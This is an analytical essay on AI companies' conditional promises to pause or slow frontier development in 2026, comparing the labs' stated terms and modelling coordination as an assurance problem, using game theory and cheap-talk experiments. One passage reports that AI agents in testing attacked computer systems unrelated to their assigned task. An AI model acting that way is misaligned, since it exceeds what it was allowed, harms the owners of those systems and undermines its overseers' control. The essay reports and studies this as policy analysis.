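# The assurance problem in AI labs' calls for a coordinated pause

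## What does it mean for an AI lab to pause only if others do?

Leaders of several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models say that the field should slow down, but that their own company should slow down or pause only if its rivals do too. A promise to act if others act is a conditional commitment. Critics suspect that such a promise requires nothing of the company, because the condition may never be met. Defenders answer that a company that stops alone gives up its place in the field and leaves the danger about as great as before.

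At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had endorsed the essay's direction, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

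Anthropic and OpenAI had released five new models between them by the end of that month, according to Last Week in AI (2026). Most were cheaper or mid-tier models, so the releases are better evidence of continued ordinary competition than of either company pushing the limit of what AI could do at the time. Anthropic later delayed one stage of its next model's training, but by early December none of the four companies had announced a general halt.

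### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Campaigners were already calling for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about pausing, partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI.

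Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain because it measures quantity and ignores quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. People still set the direction. Claude could match or outperform skilled researchers at running a well-specified experiment, but it was far worse than they were at judging which goals were worth pursuing.

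Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, in the extreme case without human involvement. No lab had reached that extreme when Anthropic wrote in June. The partial form already matters for a pause because it makes both continuing and stopping alone riskier. If each model speeds up work on the next, safety researchers have less time between models, and a lab that stops while its rivals continue falls behind faster.

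Amodei's other reason was a set of security incidents during testing. In the most serious, AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. He reported milder cases across the industry, including at Anthropic. The damage was small, but he worries that agents with the same disposition and greater ability could do catastrophic damage, and he thought such ability might be only 6 to 12 months away. This is a forecast by the head of one company, and other observers may put the date later. Still, the incidents gave the argument real examples of misbehaviour, which it lacked in 2023.

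### Labs, pauses and pacing

A promise to pause "if the others do" is incomplete until somebody specifies who the others are. The term "frontier lab" loosely covers companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Berkowitz counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) added Meta to the rivals whose agreement Anthropic would presumably need. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington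 for a way to slow AI*. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed among China's leading labs.

An offer to pause only if others do is also incomplete until somebody specifies what would stop. A pause is a temporary stop to training or using more capable models, and it can cover all of that work or a specified part. Pacing, the term the labs have used since the July statement, means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. In Amodei's version, companies keep training but take enough time to align their models (make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

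"Pause" and "slowdown" are often used together, but a lab can support one without the other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", less than six months after Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to pause. These positions can be reconciled if a pause is held in reserve for worse times. Even so, Amodei is now asking other companies to join a slowdown rather than a pause.

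In a unilateral pause, one lab pauses regardless of what others do, while in a coordinated pause, several labs or states begin pausing together on agreed terms. Anthropic has tried a small unilateral pause. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period during which a new model may not be used to make later models more capable.

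Stopping one part of a lab's work may not slow the whole by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it as AI took over more of the research. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the first estimate is slightly too low, and all such estimates depend on debatable assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Still, they show why it is hard to judge what a "pause" would achieve without knowing which work would stop.

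An agreement among US labs could begin sooner than one that includes China, but it would be useful for less time. Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes his estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Yet in September Amodei hoped that slowing down would give alignment work "an extra year or two". By his estimate, a slowdown confined to the United States and its allies would end too soon to provide that much time, unless something else, such as the export controls he supports, held Chinese labs back. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too few and that making the risk very small would take many, which makes China's participation close to a requirement.

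### The coordination reply

Outsiders have challenged the labs to stop or slow down on their own. "It is their company. They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July signatories, as quoted in The Next Web. In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) says the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but attributes their reluctance to competition, planned stock-market listings and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China.

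The labs answer that a lab does not have to pause alone, because only a joint pause would reduce the risk.

1. If one lab pauses alone, the lead passes to a rival and the field moves about as fast as before.
2. A lone pause also removes a careful lab from the frontier, where it has the most influence over how others build AI.
3. The lab would join a joint pause if it could verify that the others were keeping to it.
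4. So the lab may continue for now.

The small gap between labs is the strongest support for the claim that a lone pause would change who leads. If US companies are only a few months apart, a lab that stopped for half a year would probably fall behind several rivals. Anthropic conceded in June that one lab could pause immediately, but objected that this would change the front-runner without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had been blunter in February, when the company dropped its pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan reported him as saying that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

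Kaplan's wording is too strong for a lab at the very front. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress spurs its rivals on, its pause should slow them at least a little. Nobody has measured how much, and the effect could be too small to matter. Still, the coordination reply is safer with Anthropic's June wording, that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one.

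The case for keeping a careful lab at the frontier rests on what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. A leading company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, and it can make good practice a selling point. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, and he has a stake in the conclusion, but it is a plausible account of how one company's standards spread. A more serious problem is that the argument works only for a lab that really is more careful than its rivals, and every lab can believe that about itself.

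Outsiders can hardly test a lab's promise to join a pause. Nolan noted that Anthropic made its June statement a week after filing confidential papers for a stock-market listing, and that some observers took the statement for hype. But even a sincere promise would have the same practical weakness, because Anthropic tied its commitment to systems that would let labs verify one another's restraint, and those systems did not exist. The "for now" in the conclusion therefore means until they do.

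The argument also assumes, though its defenders seldom say so, that a lab does no wrong by contributing to a danger that would remain even if the lab paused. Someone could accept all the factual claims and still reject this moral assumption.

### The assurance problem

If the reply is sound for one lab, it is equally sound for any rival that can truthfully say the same things, and they all continue. This is the assurance problem, in which parties who would all cooperate if they were sure of the others fail to do so because none is sure. For example, miners may all enter an unsafe pit even though each would refuse if the rest did, because a miner who refuses alone loses the job and the pit opens anyway. This can happen even if no one is greedy or dishonest. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described the labs' situation similarly in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that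 going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Conditional promises help solve the assurance problem, since they let each lab know that the others are willing to pause. The protest group Stop the AI Race has made such promises its central demand. At a San Francisco protest in March 2026, its organiser, Michael Trazzi, told reporters that once everyone agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this", according to ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The group marched again in July, asking every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab in the world credibly did so. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised the demand as elegant. The demand doesn't require any company to go first, so it leaves open how a pause would start. If every lab waits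 for the others to stop, no lab will stop, even though all of them are keeping their promises.

Some sceptics think the labs face a harder problem than a lack of assurance. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state and business would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a large and unwilling government even if its cheating were obvious. On that view, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting even when sure that the others will cooperate, so reassurance alone would not help. Anthropic itself calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Its promise to join a verified pause makes sense only if checks can make quiet defection hard enough, and if a lab that knows the others have stopped would rather stop too.

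If the labs do face an assurance problem, they lack a shared set of terms and a way to check compliance, and people can work on both. Whether the coordination reply excuses the labs for carrying on may then depend on how much they have done to make a joint pause possible. A lab that spends money and political effort on this has a better claim to the reply than one that promises to pause if others do and then waits. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and one of the July signatories, wrote that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

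## What have the labs promised, and on what conditions?

How far critics can hold a lab to a conditional promise depends on the wording, and the labs' wording has changed a good deal since 2018. The two oldest promises were firm, and neither required a joint pause. Most statements from 2026 depend on rivals, governments or both, and few commit anyone to stop.

### Two early promises

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would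 depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise suits an organisation that cares more about how AGI turns out than about who builds it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Campaigners against the company's restructuring quoted the remark in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

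The Charter clause doesn't require anyone to pause. OpenAI would stop competing with a qualifying rival and help it instead, which would ease the race while the work continued. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI to qualify, and in December 2026 it was still competing with all the other big labs.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up. The promise was part of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for when it may train or release a more capable model. The policy required stronger security and testing as models became capable of more dangerous things. Anthropic's commitment did not require any other lab to act first. However, the company said it might loosen the rules in an emergency,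 for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

### How the terms changed in early 2026

When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause, Hassabis said "I think so." This is the closest the head of another leading lab has come to a conditional promise to pause, but it is a weak one because the question was only about advocacy. He did not say whether Google DeepMind would stop training, for how long, or how he would check that the others had stopped.

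A month later Anthropic replaced its 2023 pledge with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter measures are now recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay its own development, but only if its leaders judge both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

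The condition about being ahead follows from the coordination reply. A delay by the leader slows the front of the field, while a lab in third place that delays mostly just loses its position. But the leading US labs are close together and their order can change with each release, so Anthropic could often say in good faith that it was not clearly ahead. The promise is therefore weakest when the race is closest, which is when a lab has the most reason to skimp on safety. The condition also requires Anthropic to know how its competitors are doing, whereas the 2023 rule required it to know only about its own models and safeguards.

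The change has a reasonable defence. Kaplan's remarks in February suggest that Anthropic would not have stopped while its competitors pressed ahead. If so, the old pledge was misleading, and outsiders are better off knowing what the company will do. But they have also lost Anthropic's promise to stop training regardless of what its rivals did.

### Anthropic's June statement

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to join a verified pause ("we expect that we would"), but it did not promise to. Its offer also depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

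Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it proposed no answers. It had some reason to hold back, since rivals might distrust terms that a competitor had drafted alone. Instead, it promised to organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies, and to "take actions" towards the necessary systems, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company did not say which actions. OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before.

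The statement appeared in a research essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm that studies AI's effects on society. Anthropic did not put it in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains rules for the company's own conduct.

In July, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if needed. The labs would no longer have to judge one another's restraint, but a US-led body might have little power over Chinese labs.

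### Amodei's three steps and the endorsements

Amodei's September essay set out a plan in three steps, each of which needs more parties than the last.

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors continuing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.
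2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, without underrating how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and he considers it the key to verifying any later promise about pace. He was less definite about the other two steps, writing that some kinds of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support and that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

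The endorsements that day were short. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details "need working through" but the direction was correct. Berkowitz observed the next morning that it was not yet clear whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant.

Altman went furthest. In a post reproduced in full in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and firmly promised outside evaluators employee-like access, saying "we will do the same". He did not commit OpenAI to slowing down if Anthropic did, or give terms on which it would.

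Nine days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed the company's goals. The first was to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. It also called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and shared rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI evidently saw no contradiction between pacing frontier AI development and automating AI research. Amodei, by contrast, had written that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

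### OpenAI's call for limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

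Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The commitment is hard to test because a lab could go on building for years while sincerely believing that people were still in control.

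The proposal is more specific about measurement than earlier statements, since OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs observed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

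Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint is fair until the labs agree on a judge, because each lab would decide for itself when it had shown enough. But it is too harsh about the principle, because a limit that can rise still stops a lab that cannot show adequate safeguards, provided that someone else judges the evidence.

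### The conditions side by side

In the table, "not named" means that the key passage of a statement leaves the point open. Its author may have said more elsewhere.

| Statement | Who else must join | What must stop or slow | Proof required | Who judges | Date or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to AGI, which carries on | OpenAI's competition with that rival | Not named | OpenAI | For example, an even or better chance of AGI within two years |
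| Anthropic's policy, 2023 (since replaced) | Nobody | Anthropic's training of more capable models | Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic | When abilities outrun safeguards |
| Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | The other big AI companies | Not named | Not named | Not named | None |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Nobody, but Anthropic must be ahead | Anthropic's development | Not named | Anthropic's leaders | When Anthropic leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
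| Anthropic, June 2026 | Labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | Frontier development | Each lab can verify that the others have stopped or slowed | Left open | Left open |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Makers of frontier models | Release of unvetted models, and the industry's pace if needed | Vetting before release | A US-led standards body | No date |
| Amodei, September 2026, step 1 | Nobody | Nothing | Embedded evaluators' findings | The evaluators | Immediately |
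| Amodei, step 2 | Frontier labs in democracies | "Unchecked" progress | Embedded evaluators' findings | Not named | None |
| Amodei, step 3 | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Not named | Checks not yet designed | Not named | None |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September 2026 | Not named | The pace of progress | Embedded evaluators (Altman only) | Not named | None |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Every frontier lab | Progress past agreed limits | A demonstration of sufficient safeguards | Not named | A first threshold, at a level not yet set |

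None of the statements gives a date on which a lab would stop or slow down. Where a lab has named a usable trigger for holding back, it has also made itself the judge of whether the trigger has occurred. The June statement avoids that weakness by requiring proof that other labs can check, but it names no trigger.

The labs use their firmest language for steps that they can take alone and without interrupting training. Amodei was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI "will" have them. Anthropic only "expect[s]" to take part in a joint pause, and Hassabis thinks he would advocate one. Their caution about a joint pause is partly honest, since no company controls whether one happens or can foresee the circumstances in which it might. But a lab could still make a firm conditional promise, such as to stop a specified kind of training within 30 days of a named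 inspector confirming that three named rivals have done so. That would require no more unilateral sacrifice than the June statement, and rivals could plan around it.

### Which countries have to take part

Anthropic's two main statements set different conditions. The June condition for a pause requires labs in several countries to stop, which in practice probably means including China, because the four biggest labs all belong to American companies. The second step of Amodei's September plan requires only labs in democracies to slow down, and he would keep any slowdown shorter than the American lead. If all four companies signed an agreement, they could begin the September plan, but Anthropic could still say that its June condition had not been met.

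OpenAI's position is less clear, because it has not said whether it would observe limits that Chinese labs rejected. It addressed its November proposal to every frontier lab, and in September it asked for US-led international standards.

In his November essay, Amodei put less weight on China as a reason for haste. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese AI and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to restrain Chinese AI, including the Chip Security Act. His argument helps the case for starting a pause without China, but it leaves open what the labs should do when the lead runs out.

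### Conditions that cannot both be met

OpenAI's 2018 Charter conflicts with Anthropic's June statement. The Charter's promise depends on one company continuing to build AGI, while a coordinated pause requires every participant to stop. Suppose Anthropic came close to building AGI and OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI would stop competing with Anthropic and start helping it. Under the June statement, however, Anthropic would treat a verified halt by its rivals as a reason to halt too. If Anthropic halted, OpenAI would have no active project to help. If it continued with OpenAI's help, its project would speed up and there would be no pause.

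Anthropic's February rule binds a lab only while it is in the lead, so even if other labs copied the rule, it could never bind two of them at once. The leader could slow down until a rival overtook it, and the duty to slow would then pass to the rival. That might still slow the field somewhat, but only if each lab admitted when it was in the lead.

A third conflict depends on terms the labs have yet to settle. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it would restrict only progress beyond an agreed threshold. If the first threshold were well above current models, OpenAI could comply fully while training at full speed, and Anthropic's June condition would remain unmet. Amodei also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher. These aims are compatible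 if people keep a real part in the process, as OpenAI says it intends, but they conflict if Anthropic's limit covers the sort of automated research that OpenAI puts first among its goals.

### Agreement on pacing is not agreement on a pause

The four companies' leaders agreed in September on pacing, which lets training continue. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He instead proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

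Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise of a unilateral pause, with no condition about rivals. It is hard to reconcile with the argument that a pause must be coordinated, because stopping alone would hand the lead to someone else whether or not Anthropic had lost confidence. Perhaps Amodei thinks that a company should not build something it believes to be unsafe, whatever others do. If so, he and his critics disagree partly about how much danger should count as unsafe, and he has not said how much evidence would change his mind.

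Some critics think that slowing AI development without stopping it does not address the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading that Anthropic's new waiting period would last 14 days. The comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge in time, whereas Amodei is betting that evaluators and better alignment methods will help developers see dangers earlier. If he is wrong, a modest slowdown would only delay the catastrophe.

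Lifland and his colleagues would reverse Amodei's sequence by pausing first to help bring about an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Anthropic's June statement, by contrast, makes a pause conditional on other labs being ready to stop.

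When Amodei calls a joint pause "infeasible," he is also predicting what other people will do. A joint pause is feasible only if enough labs and governments think it is worth preparing for, and they will be less inclined to prepare if the head of a leading lab tells them it cannot be done. Anthropic's June offer depends on that preparation.

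## Why can labs that all want a pause fail to start one?

Whether pausing is a good choice for a lab depends on what its rivals do, so it has to guess their choices before making its own. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s. Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) is about how much a society should save and invest, but it draws a distinction that applies to any group whose members would all gain from cooperating.

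The assurance problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which Sen called the isolation paradox when many people play it. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a person's best choice only if everybody else cooperates (Hammond, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, 2008). Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects somebody to leave has good reason to leave too.

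### One lab and one rival

Suppose two labs must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or keep racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to the lab making the choice.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Nobody has measured these values. They only illustrate how a lab that sincerely wants a joint pause might rank the outcomes. A joint pause is best because it reduces the danger and lets both labs keep their positions. A lab that races alone takes the lead, but much of the danger remains. Pausing alone is worst because the lab loses its position and the danger remains, for the reasons given in the coordination reply.

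Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing course alone. If both labs pause, either would lower its payoff from 4 to 3 by racing. If both race, either would lower its payoff from 2 to 0 by pausing. Both labs prefer the joint pause, but that preference isn't enough to get them from racing to pausing.

A lab must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will pause before pausing is as good a choice as racing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4 if the rival pauses and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3 if the rival pauses and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, on average. Pausing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

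A lab that wants a joint pause but is only 60% sure its rival will pause should therefore race, since racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4. If the rival then learns of this doubt, it should lose its own confidence and expect the lab to race.

### Four rivals instead of one

The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab has four rivals, a pause works only if all four join, and each decides independently with the same probability *q* of pausing. The chance that all four pause is *q*⁴, which must reach 2/3, so each rival must be about 90% likely to pause. If each were 80% likely, the chance would be only 41%, and the lab should race.

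The calculation makes two strong assumptions. One is that labs decide independently, which may not be true, since they read the same incident reports and several answer to the same government. If all four rivals were certain to make the same choice, a two-thirds chance of their pausing would be enough. An event that persuades every lab at once can therefore achieve more than the same amount of persuasion spread across separate companies.

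The other assumption is that one holdout spoils the pause. This is reasonable if the holdout is level with the leaders, but less so if it is a year behind them. If a pause by any three of the four rivals were enough, and the values stayed the same, each rival would need to be only about 71% likely to pause. Insisting that every lab join makes a pause harder to start, although it also makes the pause safer once it begins.

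### What verification changes

Checks on rivals can limit how much a lab loses by pausing alone. Suppose outside inspectors or monitoring of computing power would reveal within weeks that a rival had kept racing. A lab that had paused could resume before falling far behind, so pausing alone might be worth 1.5 instead of 0. Pausing would then be worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, while racing would still be worth 2 + *p*. The probability of the rival pausing above which a lab does better to pause falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

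With four independent rivals, a lab must now be about 76% confident that each will pause, down from 90%. The table shows the confidence required in each rival when all of them have to join.

| Rivals | Without early detection | With early detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 58% |
| 4 | 90% | 76% |
| 10 | 96% | 90% |

Early detection makes a pause easier to start, but mutual racing remains stable. A lab that is sure its rivals will race still gets 2 by racing and only 1.5 by pausing. So labs could install excellent monitoring and still keep racing, each correctly expecting the others to do the same.

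The benefit of detecting cheating early also depends on how quickly a lab can restart. A company that had dispersed its research teams or rented out its chips might gain little from learning within a week that another lab had cheated. Labs may therefore enter a pause more readily if they can easily reverse it, although critics may see that reversibility as a lack of commitment.

### When racing alone pays best

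Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, and pausing alone is again worth 0. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and pausing is worth 4*p*, so racing is better at every probability. Even a lab certain that its rival would pause would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing too.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance is no longer enough without enforcement. The early detection just described doesn't solve the problem either, because a lab still does better by racing even if the value of pausing alone rises to 1.5. The labs would need a penalty for cheating, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips. In this example, a penalty worth more than 1 would be enough, and a penalty worth 2 would restore the original game exactly.

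Detection can sometimes supply the penalty. If honest labs resume as soon as they catch a cheat, the cheat's lead may be short. Suppose this cuts the value of racing alone from 5 to 3.5, while pausing alone is worth 1.5. A joint pause is then stable again, and a lab should join if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. But the threat to resume works only if inspectors find the cheating before the cheat has benefited from it. It would do little against a secret training run that produced a decisive lead.

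### Can the labs reassure each other by talking?

Announcing a pause may not give labs the confidence they need in one another. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that in some games even a sincere-sounding agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

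The two-lab example is one of those games. A lab that intends to pause wants its rival to pause too, since it then gets 4 rather than 0. A lab that intends to race also wants its rival to pause, since it then gets 3 rather than 2. Both kinds of lab have the same reason to announce a pause, so a rival cannot tell from the announcement which kind made it.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument in 1996 but suspected that talk would often lead people to the better outcome anyway. *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) sets out two standards of credibility that explain the disagreement. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In the assurance game, "We will pause" is self-committing,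 because a lab that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing. It does not meet the stricter standard of self-signalling in that game, and it meets neither standard in the prisoner's dilemma.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the dispute on students in Barcelona, who played for small sums with changing, anonymous partners. One version of his game had the same structure as the two-lab example, with each payoff in pesetas equal to ten times the example's value plus 50. Without communication, both players cooperated in 21% of pairings. When one player could first send a written note stating which move they intended to make, both cooperated in 84%.

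The same kind of note was almost useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but players cooperated only 10% of the time, and both players in a pair cooperated in 2 of 90 pairings.

The timing of the message also mattered. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument was strongest when a speaker chose an action first and sent a message afterwards. Charness tested this in a slightly riskier version of the assurance game. Both players cooperated in 88% of pairings when senders wrote the note before choosing, but in only 38% when they had to choose first, though groups varied greatly in the second case. This result is worrying for labs because they schedule training runs and order chips far in advance. A rival may reasonably suspect that a chief executive who calls for restraint has already settled the company's plans.

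*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found more support for Aumann. Its 160 subjects in Manchester also played with changing partners, but both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game where a player planning to play safe had no reason to mislead the other, talk raised the rate of the best outcome from 2% to 70%. In a game of Aumann's type, talk raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even when both players announced that they would cooperate, they did so less than half the time.

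In the Aumann-type game, communication also raised the share of pairings in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. Some subjects evidently believed the other player's announcement, cooperated, and lost out when the other player did not. A lab would be in the same position if it paused because a rival said it would pause, and the rival then kept going.

Charness later used the Manchester payoffs with his own one-way notes, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairings, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. He suggested that simultaneous messages might be harder to interpret, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. The labs' situation is closer to Manchester's because several companies speak at once, but unlike the students in both experiments, chief executives speak publicly and have reputations to lose. Their statements should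 therefore give other labs some assurance, but the experiments give no reason to think that statements alone would be enough to start a pause.

### Which game are the labs in?

The answer depends mainly on whether a lab that knew its rivals had stopped would prefer to stop too, as in an assurance problem, or to keep going, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The labs' statements are weak evidence, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it would stop if others did. The Barcelona students freely promised to cooperate in a game where they had no intention of doing so.

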